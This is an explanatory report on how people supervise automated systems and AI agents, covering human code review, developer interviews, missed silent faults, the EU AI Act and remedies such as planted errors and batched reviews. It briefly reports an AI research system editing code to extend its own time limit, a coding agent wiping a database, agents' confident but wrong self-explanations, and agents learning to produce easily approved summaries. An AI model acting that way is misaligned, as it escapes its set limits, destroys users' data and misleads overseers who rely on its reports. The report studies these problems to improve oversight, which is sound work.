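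People also intervened before the robots needed help. They redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end or did not trust it to get past an obstacle. The researchers first measured neglect time by letting robots run until they got stuck, which consistently overestimated how long people would leave the robots alone. A company that estimates fan-out from how long an agent can run in a test could make the same mistake.

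Pilots in drone experiments have other tasks that compete with directing the vehicle. In a 2005 study by Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang, 36 licensed pilots flew simulated military missions with one drone and with two. They had to navigate, search for targets and monitor the drones' systems. Some had an autopilot, some heard an automatic alert when a system failed, and some had neither. Both aids improved overall performance by reducing workload and interference between tasks. *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003) also covered flying two drones.

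The fan-out formula predicts the benefit of the autopilot, because a drone that steers itself can go longer without attention. The benefit of the alerts shows a limit of the formula, which treats all attention as interchangeable even though a pilot can hear an alert while looking at a map. A second visual display might have helped less. The pilots never flew more than two drones, so the experiment does not show how many they could have managed with these aids. The aids were also reliable, unlike the alarms that cause so much trouble in hospitals.

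### Code review when AI writes the code

In software teams, work often queues up at code review. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before the team merges it into the product. AI agents can produce pull requests much faster than people can read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of new pull requests.

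The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review on average. Pull requests also became longer, so the average amount each reviewer had to read more than doubled.

| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21 | 44 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
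| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated system | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed at least as much code in total as before. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. If the percentages in the table apply to the same periods, the number that a person commented on rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

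Less human review did not lead to a visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid, or "reverted", a change that had caused trouble fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. If human reviewers had been catching many serious faults that now got through, these figures would probably have become worse. They are evidence in favour of the company's approach, and suggest that automated reviewers caught some of the faults or that much of the earlier human review had found little of importance.

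He and colleagues do not conclude that quality was unaffected. Reverts and quick fixes miss faults that take months to appear, and they do not measure whether the code has become harder to maintain. A team that reads less of its code may also notice fewer reasons to revert it. The result is therefore evidence against a sudden deterioration but not a slow one. The company was an unusually favourable place for AI, so other companies may not get the same result.

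Public software projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of it. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors more equally, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for much of it. For "fleet operators", who run many agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents cannot explain all of the difference between fleet operators and other programmers. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit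 review.

If teams do not skip reviews, the extra code may pile up before it reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, developers recorded 180% more changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects and produced only 30% more releases, or finished versions for users.

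The researchers explain this with a model in which AI output and human work are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, where zero would mean that more of one is useless without more of the other. If AI output A and human work H both start at 1 and matter equally, then

output = (½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If H stays the same, doubling A raises output by 21%, and no increase in A can raise it by more than 26%, because people still have to review the code and prepare it for release. The equal weights are only an illustration, but output has a limit whenever the elasticity is below 1 and human work does not increase.

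The pattern fits a human bottleneck, but it does not show that review is the cause. A team might put more changes into each release, or release on a fixed schedule. AI tools might split the same amount of work into more, smaller changes. Extra code may also take time to become finished products.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Some of the extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. Faster code review would not solve either problem.

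## How people oversee AI agents in practice

Most research on supervising automated systems was done in cockpits, control rooms and simulations of them. How far it applies to supervising an AI agent depends on how similar the work is.

### Autopilots and AI agents compared

| | Autopilot or plant control system | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| How often it makes errors | Rarely, in routine use | Varies widely with the task |
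| Signs of an error | Often an abnormal reading, if a display shows it | Often none, because faulty work can look finished |
| Correct value to compare with | Usually exists, such as a heading or a pressure | Often missing for text, plans and designs |
| Who sets the pace | The aircraft or the process | The agent while it runs, the person afterwards |
| Who supervises | A trained operator | Usually the user, who also wants the result |
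| Cost of stopping | Often high | Usually low, unless the agent has already done something irreversible |

Someone whose agent makes mistakes every day has more reason to stay alert than a pilot whose autopilot has worked for years. This advantage will shrink as agents improve, and it may already be small. In the flight simulation with automated gauges, people did not catch a larger share of failures when the automation failed more often.

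Older automated systems also hid errors. The electronic chart on the *Royal Majesty* looked right for more than a day while it was wrong. But Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, point out that users of AI agents hand over discretion as well as action. An autopilot holds a heading in a fixed way, while an agent chooses its own method, so its supervisor may have to judge the method as well as the result. They give the example of the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past a time limit during testing, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

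Bainbridge asked by what standard an operator should judge a machine that outperforms them. The question is harder when there is no single correct answer, because two competent people can disagree about whether a plan or a report is good. Software is easier to judge because people can run it and test what it does.

Research on people suddenly taking over from automation applies poorly to most office work with agents, because a programmer can pause an agent and think, while the crew that crashed near Cali had to work out their mistake as the aircraft descended. The research is more relevant when agents can change live systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites a case in which a coding agent wiped a company's working database.

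The most important difference between users of AI agents and pilots may be that the user both wants the work finished and has to check it. A user waiting for a report has a reason to accept it, because every objection delays it. Pilots also want to arrive, but they have training, set procedures and a colleague to hold them to their checks.

The research on divided attention and misplaced trust carries over best to AI agents, because its findings depend only on people having other work to do and a machine they usually rely on.

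### Steering an agent before it starts

Supervision can begin before an agent does anything. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most used agents every day.

Some developers kept a file of standing instructions for the agent, or a list of things it must never delete. Others did not change the default settings. Many drafted a plan with the agent and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. One developer learned to do this after an agent made an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, made a conflicting decision in another part.

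Developers spend time on these instructions to reduce the time they spend on checks and corrections. But they said they could not always tell in advance how much detail an agent needed, or when explaining the task would take more effort than the agent saved. Some spelled out things that any colleague would have understood, such as which programming language to use.

Passi and Singh saw a similar problem during fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary laboratory tasks. The team debated how much of the scientific method to include in an agent's instructions. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code.

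With minimal instructions, the agent had to guess more of the method and could get it wrong. With maximal instructions, the scientists had already done much of the thinking, and the project's supervisor worried that they might "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the maximal prompt but used more computing. Detailed instructions may therefore cost more money as well as take up the scientist's time.

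### Watching an agent work

The developers rarely watched their agents run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers had divided the work into small tasks, which agents finished quickly. The finding may not hold for longer tasks, in which an early mistake has more time to spread.

Developers who noticed trouble usually did so from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Intervening was not always easy. One developer said that giving an agent the right information halfway through did not get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. An agent's written reasoning could also be misleading. One developer estimated that the agent's explanation of its own actions was wrong 10% of the time, but it sounded confident anyway.

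Passi and Singh think supervisors need a few telling signs more than a full record of what an agent is doing. In one laboratory task, an agent had to use video of fruit flies to label when a leg was on the ground and when it was swinging in the air. The lead researcher looked at a graph of the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If not, the agent is probably analysing the wrong data.

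Checking a graph of an agent's results takes seconds but can miss a small error. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs and the graph still looks plausible.

The example shows what a useful sign looks like, but it does not show that a supervisor could act on it in time. The team mostly examined the agents' output and records after the agents had finished, and did not watch them continuously.

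### Checking finished work

A supervisor who reviews an agent's work after it finishes can read without time pressure, but may have a lot to read. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. It had to name the two cities farthest apart from west to east among the US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, someone would need half an hour just to read them.

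Checking only the answer is quicker, but can miss a faulty method. Another task in the biology laboratory was to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the result fell within the range the scientists had set for a correct answer. They discovered the error only when they looked at the agent's method.

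These cases show how an agent's mistakes can escape notice, but a few examples from one laboratory do not show how often they do.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the developers they interviewed checked an agent's code most carefully when it would become part of a large existing product. One developer read and approved every line, partly because coworkers would expect an explanation of how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

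Developers found the agent's code harder to review than their own because they had not worked through the problem themselves. One spent a surprisingly long time trying to make a small change, such as altering a font size. Each correction also required another review, because the agent might change something else while fixing a fault.

To save time, developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They judged the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
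- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output or a summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know well.

One developer used an agent to write a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They read every line, and the code "looked legit" to them. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed, although agreement is weak evidence if both tend to make the same mistakes.

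Dhanorkar and colleagues first disagreed about whether to call these shortcuts risky or ways of coping, but came to consider them necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Tests can be a good substitute for reading code if they cover everything the program has to do. One developer argued that people could then stop looking at the code and take full responsibility for the tests. The interviews cannot show whether the developers' tests were good enough or how many faults they missed.

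### Confident people who missed the fault

The 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* checked AI output more or less carefully depending on the circumstances. One said they accepted lower quality when they were in a rush. Another checked at first but stopped once the AI seemed to be doing a good job. A third became more careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

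This is sensible if people have a fair idea of how likely the AI is to make an error and how likely they are to catch it. An experiment in the same work suggests they often do not. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python used an agent to write six small programs, in two rounds of three. Each round included one correct program, one with a fault that made automatic checks fail, and one with a "silent" fault that the checks did not detect. Participants could not move on until the checks passed, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

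One program was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows how far they got in their checks.

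| Stage | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two faults without following all these steps.)

Most participants made an effort, but many of their checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code, could not have found the fault. In five tasks, people had the evidence in front of them but did not recognise what it meant, much like the users of the simulated life-support system who opened the right readings without taking them in.

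People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. This does not prove that taking longer helps, because fixing a fault also takes time. Those who fixed the fault also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that measured supervision by counting clicks and messages could therefore miss some of the best supervision.

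Programming skill seemed to help people fix silent faults. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and only seven were advanced.

Participants also improved, fixing 28% of the silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier programs had done. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but more of their checks revealed the fault and they interpreted the results better. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

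A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this evidence is weak.

The researchers planted the faults, and some were much harder to find than others. People fixed between 8% and 75% of them depending on the task, so the overall rate is weak evidence about professional work. One participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that a serious one would deserve more checking. Low stakes could explain why people checked little, but not why they were so confident in the result.

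### Does supervision wear down the supervisor?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue a goal, approve the agent's actions and follow more information than anyone could read, so the user takes shortcuts. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have kept the user's skills and judgement in practice. The user becomes worse at spotting mistakes and approves more of them.

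They add that if developers treat approval as a sign of success and use it in training, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve. Users would then have even less reason to look closely.

The steps of this argument have very different support.

| Step | Main support |
|---|---|
| Users approve actions without proper attention | Data, including Anthropic's test with dangerous commands |
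| Users rely on shortcuts | Interviews with developers |
| Skills and critical thinking decline with AI use | Some data, mostly from people doing other tasks with AI |
| Users become less able to step in | Analogy with older automation |
| Training on approvals makes agents harder to supervise | Inference, partly from studies of chatbots that flatter users |

The evidence for the third step includes brain recordings that showed less connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but this might only mean that the task required less thought at the time. The fall in adenoma detection at Polish clinics is more direct evidence because it concerns professionals working without AI after a period of using it, though it may have had other causes.

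These studies concern people who use AI to do a task, which is not quite the same as supervising it. Someone who tests an agent's work thoroughly might get better at finding faults. In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, people with more experience of agents were not measurably better or worse at fixing silent faults, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Only a study that followed the same people over time could show whether supervision was changing them. Passi also co-wrote both the interview study and the laboratory study, so the three works are not independent.

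One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Results improved in the second round of the programming experiment, which gives the objection some support. But those participants saw how their programs had done, while many users never learn which faults they missed.

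Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better tools and clearer explanations will solve the problem, and several of their proposed remedies are tools. But they argue that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no screen design alone can fully solve approval fatigue in long sessions or make up for a mismatch between the user's abilities and how the system works.

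Mitchell and colleagues argue that making AI systems reliable enough to need no human supervision would take advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences can reward agreeable output over correct output. These are good reasons to keep supervising AI systems for now, but checking every piece of work may stop being worthwhile if errors become rare and minor enough.

### What European law asks of a supervisor

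The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human supervision of "high-risk" AI systems. These include some systems used in education, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. An agent that writes ordinary office software would not usually count. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that a supervisor can, as appropriate:

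- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from features such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities can be exempt. Checking separately may be important. In Skitka's experiment, adding a second crew member did not reduce errors, but the two worked side by side.

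These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as education and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties were delayed partly because European standards bodies twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that companies need. By October 2026 they had published only one.

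In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that Article 14 should not place the duty to address automation bias on the provider alone. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the organisation using the system controls the supervisor's workload and working conditions, which also affect the bias. The Act requires that organisation to choose competent supervisors, but not to make them aware of automation bias.

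They also warn that providers might only display a notice about the bias. Even a full explanation only partly protected Skitka's students from following wrong instructions. Enforcement would also be difficult, because proving that someone relied too much on a machine usually requires knowing what the right decision was.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has examined why supervision fails in practice. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions, which fall into three groups:

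- **The machine:** it will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and it will hand over to a person in unusual cases.
- **People and machines together:** automation does not influence human judgement; a decision is not automated if a person supervises it; supervisors have the authority to decide; people and machines work better together; supervisors have the means to override the machine; explanations improve supervision; and supervision can make up for a machine's defects.
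- **The supervisor:** people know what to do, are able to do it, and have the right intentions.

Some of these assumptions hold in particular cases, though not as general rules. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers with far fewer readings. Explanations can help too, but the EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation.

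The EDPS's cases also show that a formal power to override a system may have little practical effect. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change a person's category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes.

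Australia's "Robodebt" system, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared people's tax records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency, and often issued debt notices when the figures differed. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. A stop button would have made little difference, because staff already had the power to intervene.

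## Ways to reduce the burden, and how well they work

Supervision fails for different reasons, so a remedy for one may do nothing about another. For example, a break can help someone who has stared at a screen for too long, but not someone whose manager expects 200 decisions a day. Most remedies also add work.

Partly automated cars, which steer and control their speed while the driver watches the road, show how limited the usual remedies can be. In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) found that seven carmakers selling such systems around 2017 relied mostly on instructions and on warnings to inattentive drivers. In owners' videos, a Tesla first displayed a message to hold the steering wheel. The screen began to flash after 2 more seconds and the car beeped after 15. After 30 seconds it slowed down and withdrew automatic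 steering for the rest of the drive. Only Cadillac's system used a camera that faced the driver. Most of the cars judged attention from their position in the lane or from the steering wheel, though a hand on the wheel is weak evidence that the driver is watching the road.

Cabrall and colleagues then surveyed influential research on automation in several fields and sorted its recommendations into six groups.

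| Approach | Share of studies that recommended it |
|---|---|
| Avoid giving people the supervisory role | Under 5% |
| Automate for less of the time, or in fewer conditions | About 50% |
| Change how the role feels, for example by sharing control | Under 20% |
| Train, select or reward supervisors | About 50% |
| Support the supervisor's understanding of the system | About 70% or more |
| Make use of the task and its surroundings | About 70% or more |

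These figures show what researchers recommend, not what works. Most studies recommended helping the supervisor, and very few questioned whether the job should exist.

### Giving the task back for ten minutes

People with other work tend to neglect a task that a machine usually handles. One remedy is to make them do that task by hand from time to time. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation. It used the same three tasks as the 1993 experiment, and the gauges were again automated.

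The experiment had three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second, everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes, and then the automation resumed. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly had to take over. The comparison groups had automation throughout. All the groups caught few failures during the first 40 minutes with automation. After the manual period, both groups that had one caught significantly more.

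In a review of adaptive automation, which changes who does a task as conditions change, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that people detected about 66% more failures after a period of manual control. Someone who had been catching 30 of every 100 failures would then catch about 50 and still miss half. The manual period may have reminded people what the gauges should look like, or simply that the gauges mattered. The experiment followed them for only about 40 more minutes with automation, so it does not show how often an employer would have to repeat the manual period.

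The NRC found no other study that specifically tested whether adaptive automation helps people deal with failures. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of adaptive automation and found a modest average benefit for safety, a category that included situation awareness as well as responses to failures. The benefit was about 0.30 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). Workload fell by about 0.50 standard deviations. However, some studies compared adaptive automation with no automation, so part of the benefit may come from automation in general.

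Switching between manual and automatic control can make performance worse. The NRC describes an experiment in which students played Tetris with and without a computer aid, and a change in either direction disrupted their play. In a study with a simulated ground vehicle, switching harmed performance when people were already busy. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2013) describes these handover effects as a serious problem for alternating between manual and automatic control as a long-term strategy. Supervisors would therefore do better to take the task back during a quiet period, when a mistake would also do less harm.

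Letting people choose when to switch does not necessarily help. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, some participants pressed a button whenever they wanted ten seconds of automatic tracking. These participants reported a higher workload and managed their resources worse than people who received the same switches without asking. In a separate experiment with 40 students, a computer timed the switches by comparing the strength of fast and slow brain waves to gauge how engaged each person was. This did not significantly improve performance, although people prone to complacency had better situation awareness. Both experiments switched the tracking task rather than the task people were likely to neglect, so they do not contradict the 1996 result.

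### Breaks and rotation

Breaks can counter the decline in attention during long monitoring. They fully restored the performance of participants in Mackworth's research, and even a two-minute rest helped those in Helton and Russell's experiment. It is less clear how often supervisors need breaks on the job.

The European Union allows security staff to inspect X-ray images of baggage for at most 20 minutes at a time. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about how performance changes over that time, and many airports would find longer sessions more practical. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study of screeners at airport checkpoints. When their workload was high, their detection rate began to fall after ten minutes, by 2% at first and then faster. This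 supports having a limit, but a small early decline does not show that 20 minutes is the right one.

Rotation gives people a different task instead of a rest. It may help little if the new task also involves watching a screen for rare signals. In one experiment, students who switched to watching for letters lost about as much sensitivity as those who stayed on the original task. Switching to a different kind of work may be better, but the experiment did not test that.

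Rotation adds work at each handover. If three people an hour take over a post and each needs 2 minutes with the previous person, handovers use 6 extra minutes of labour an hour. A baggage screener can start with the next bag, but someone taking over an AI agent's half-finished project might need 10 minutes to understand it, which would raise the extra labour to 30 minutes an hour. Frequent rotation therefore suits work that comes in small, separate items.

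### Planting known errors

When real faults are rare, supervisors become reluctant to report anything and get little feedback on what they miss. Many airports deal with this by planting faults through threat image projection, in which a computer adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Schwaninger and Wales note in *One year later* that the idea is older than airport screening. Donald Broadbent discussed it in 1964 for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

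The earlier example of a clerk checking 1,000 invoices suggests why planting errors might work. If only 5 invoices are faulty and the employer plants another 45 errors, a sensible clerk will flag an invoice on evidence about ten times weaker than before. This assumes that missing a planted error has consequences too. Because real errors look the same as planted ones, the clerk will catch more of the real ones but also raise more false alarms. Planted errors mainly make people more willing to report faults, rather than better at seeing them.

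They also measure performance, which is hard to do when real faults are rare. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining a large amount of data before judging any one person, and using many images that represent the items screeners have to find. The reason is partly statistical. If a screener's true detection rate is h, the rate measured from n planted images has a standard error of

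√(h × (1 − h) ÷ n).

A screener whose true detection rate is 80% will usually score between 64% and 96% on a test with 25 images, and between 76% and 84% on a test with 400. If a manager ranked staff on 25 images each, the ranking would mostly reflect chance.

The planted images also have to look real. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that some look artificial, which could undermine the method. A screener who learns to recognise badly inserted images may score well and still miss a real bomb.

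Bainbridge thought that deliberately making a computer fail more often, to keep its operator alert, would be a mistake because the operator would stop trusting it. Airports largely avoid this problem, since a fake bomb image planted in a scan is not a fault in the X-ray machine. An error planted in an AI agent's work looks like the agent's own mistake, so the user might distrust good work or spend time repairing a fault that never existed. Telling the user immediately afterwards that the error was a test should limit the damage. The system must also remove any planted error that the user misses.

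Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed that planted errors can measure supervision of AI agents, but it did not show whether planted errors improve supervision. The improvement after feedback in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment is encouraging, but the experiment had no comparison group without feedback.

### Displays that show what the system is doing

A good display helps operators maintain situation awareness. The officers of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, needed their chart to show clearly that the satellite signal had been lost. Bainbridge suggested showing operators the target values as well as the current ones, so they would not have to remember what was normal at each stage of a process.

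Bainbridge also saw a problem with this proposal, which is that operators won't watch a display if the computer hardly ever fails. A computer that can calculate the right values can also compare them with the readings and sound an alarm. Automatic control can hide a developing fault, as it did on the Boeing 747 over the Pacific, so Bainbridge wanted computers to report unusual corrections and thought that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

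The NRC reports that many studies found control-room displays gave too little information about the automation's goals, actions and performance. It describes a design by the reactor company NuScale that puts a red box around the icon of any automatic sequence that fails. Operators can see all the active sequences on one screen and open a page with more detail. The design makes sense, but a description of it is not evidence that operators catch more failures. There is better evidence for improving displays in the experiment with air traffic controllers that Wickens described, where an extra display of altitudes made the aid's first bad recommendation much less harmful.

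Users of AI systems have asked for similar help. One programmer quoted by Simkute and colleagues wanted Copilot to highlight how its suggestions differed so that choosing between them would be easier. Others found Copilot's list of suggestions harder to judge because it appeared in a separate pane from their code. These complaints suggest a simple improvement, putting what the user needs for a decision in one place. Adding a full record of the agent's actions would give users more to read.

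### Holding requests and grouping them

A system can disrupt people less by saving its questions for a natural break in their work, or by asking several at once so that they only have to return to it once.

Suppose an agent's user receives 12 requests an hour and needs 2 minutes to get back to other work after each interruption. Dealing with them one at a time costs 24 minutes an hour, besides the time spent on the requests themselves. If the agent holds its requests and presents them every T minutes, the hourly cost in minutes is

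(60 ÷ T) × 2 + 12 × (T ÷ 2) × w,

where w is the cost of making a request wait for one minute. The first part is the time spent getting back to work, and the second is the cost of delay, since a request waits for half the interval on average. If w is 0.05, the best interval is 20 minutes and the total cost is 12 minutes, half as much as before. If waiting is four times as costly, the best interval is 10 minutes and the total is 24 minutes, so grouping saves nothing.

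Grouping reviews works best when the agent has something else to do while it waits. But it lets an early mistake spread through everything the agent does before the next review, so it is a poor choice for irreversible actions.

NuScale planned to have operators check its automation at breakpoints in the machine's work instead of their own. The automation would start up a reactor in several sequences, stopping after each one so that operators could check the result and then start the next. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes something similar for AI agents, which would complete a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. Grouping the changes should also make them easier to judge, because a single change may make no sense without the others. The evidence on interruptions supports using breakpoints this way, but mostly comes from short laboratory tasks.

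### Checking the riskiest work and a random sample

When supervisors have too much work to check all of it carefully, they can check the parts that are most likely to be wrong, or most harmful if they are wrong.

Suppose an office's AI system produces 1,000 documents a week, of which 100 are complicated and 900 are routine. Errors appear in 10% of the complicated documents and 1% of the routine ones. A supervisor has time to read 150. A random selection would include about three of the 19 faulty documents. If the supervisor read all the complicated documents and 50 of the routine ones, the selection would include ten or eleven.

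The 50 routine documents are there to test the assumption that routine work is safe. If their error rate rose to 10%, the sample would contain about five errors, and the chance of its containing none would be only 0.5%. As a rule of thumb, someone who finds no errors in a random sample of n items can be 95% confident that the error rate is below

3 ÷ n.

If a reader finds no errors in a sample of 50, the upper limit on the error rate is about 6%, and with a sample of 300 it falls to 1%. These limits assume that the reader catches every error. If the reader catches only 60% of planted errors, dividing the limit by 0.6 corrects for the missed ones.

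The Swedish breast-screening trial provides strong evidence for matching the amount of checking to the risk, but it depended on a well-tested risk score, and somebody still read every image. AI agents rarely come with a risk score as good. An agent's stated confidence is not a safe substitute if it is just as high when the agent is wrong. Sorting work by risk is also a new task, and sorting errors can put dangerous work in the group that few people read.

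### Automatic checks before a person looks

Some checks do not require judgement, such as whether a program runs, a total adds up or a file contains a password. A machine can do these every time without getting tired. In Anthropic's test, an automatic check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did, which is the clearest result for any remedy with AI agents.

Having a person review the commands that such a check allows may add little protection. At the rates in that test, the check would let through 11 of every 100 dangerous commands, and a person would stop only one or two of those.

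An automatic check also makes faults rarer in the work the supervisor sees. If 50 of 1,000 drafts are faulty and the check removes 45, the share of faulty drafts falls from one in 20 to about one in 190. The supervisor then has much less reason to read each draft, and the remaining faults may be the hardest to notice. People may also take a passed check as proof that everything is right, as some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* seem to have done.

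Somebody has to write automated checks, keep them up to date and notice when they stop working. Bainbridge suggested that operators might even need "alarms on alarms". Still, a check written once can replace thousands of inspections, so automated checks are one of the few remedies that can reduce the total amount of work.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

People are more likely to accept a wrong answer if they see it before forming their own opinion. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi therefore include "pre-commitment" among their proposals in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. The user records a view or decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. If the two differ, the user has a definite reason to look again, and the record shows afterwards whether the AI changed the user's mind.

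In the Swedish trial, radiologists read each image before switching on the AI's marks. The trial did not compare this with showing the marks from the start, so it did not measure how much the order mattered.

The drawback is that the person repeats some of the work the machine was supposed to save. In the earlier example of an office worker who answers letters, the program saved an average of 2.6 minutes per reply. If the worker spent longer than that deciding what the reply should say before reading the draft, the saving would disappear. But writing one sentence, such as "refund the delivery charge but not the goods", might take 20 seconds and would expose many serious errors.

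A similar shortcut could work for longer tasks. Before an agent writes a program, a scientist can write down what the results should look like, such as a graph in which a fly's two front legs move alternately, even though the scientist cannot write a version of the program in advance to compare with the agent's. Users may not welcome this extra step. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce their over-reliance on AI.

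### Practice without automation

To help operators keep their skills, Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. A very simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but fast, accurate reactions require a realistic one. Neither kind of simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than a fixed response to each known fault. She saw little sense in training operators to follow written procedures and then relying on their intelligence.

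The reasoning for manual practice is strong, but few researchers have tested how much is enough. None of the studies that Johnson combined measured whether people kept their skills in the long term. Two tested how well people performed manually after using adaptive automation. One found no difference from people who had used fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline.

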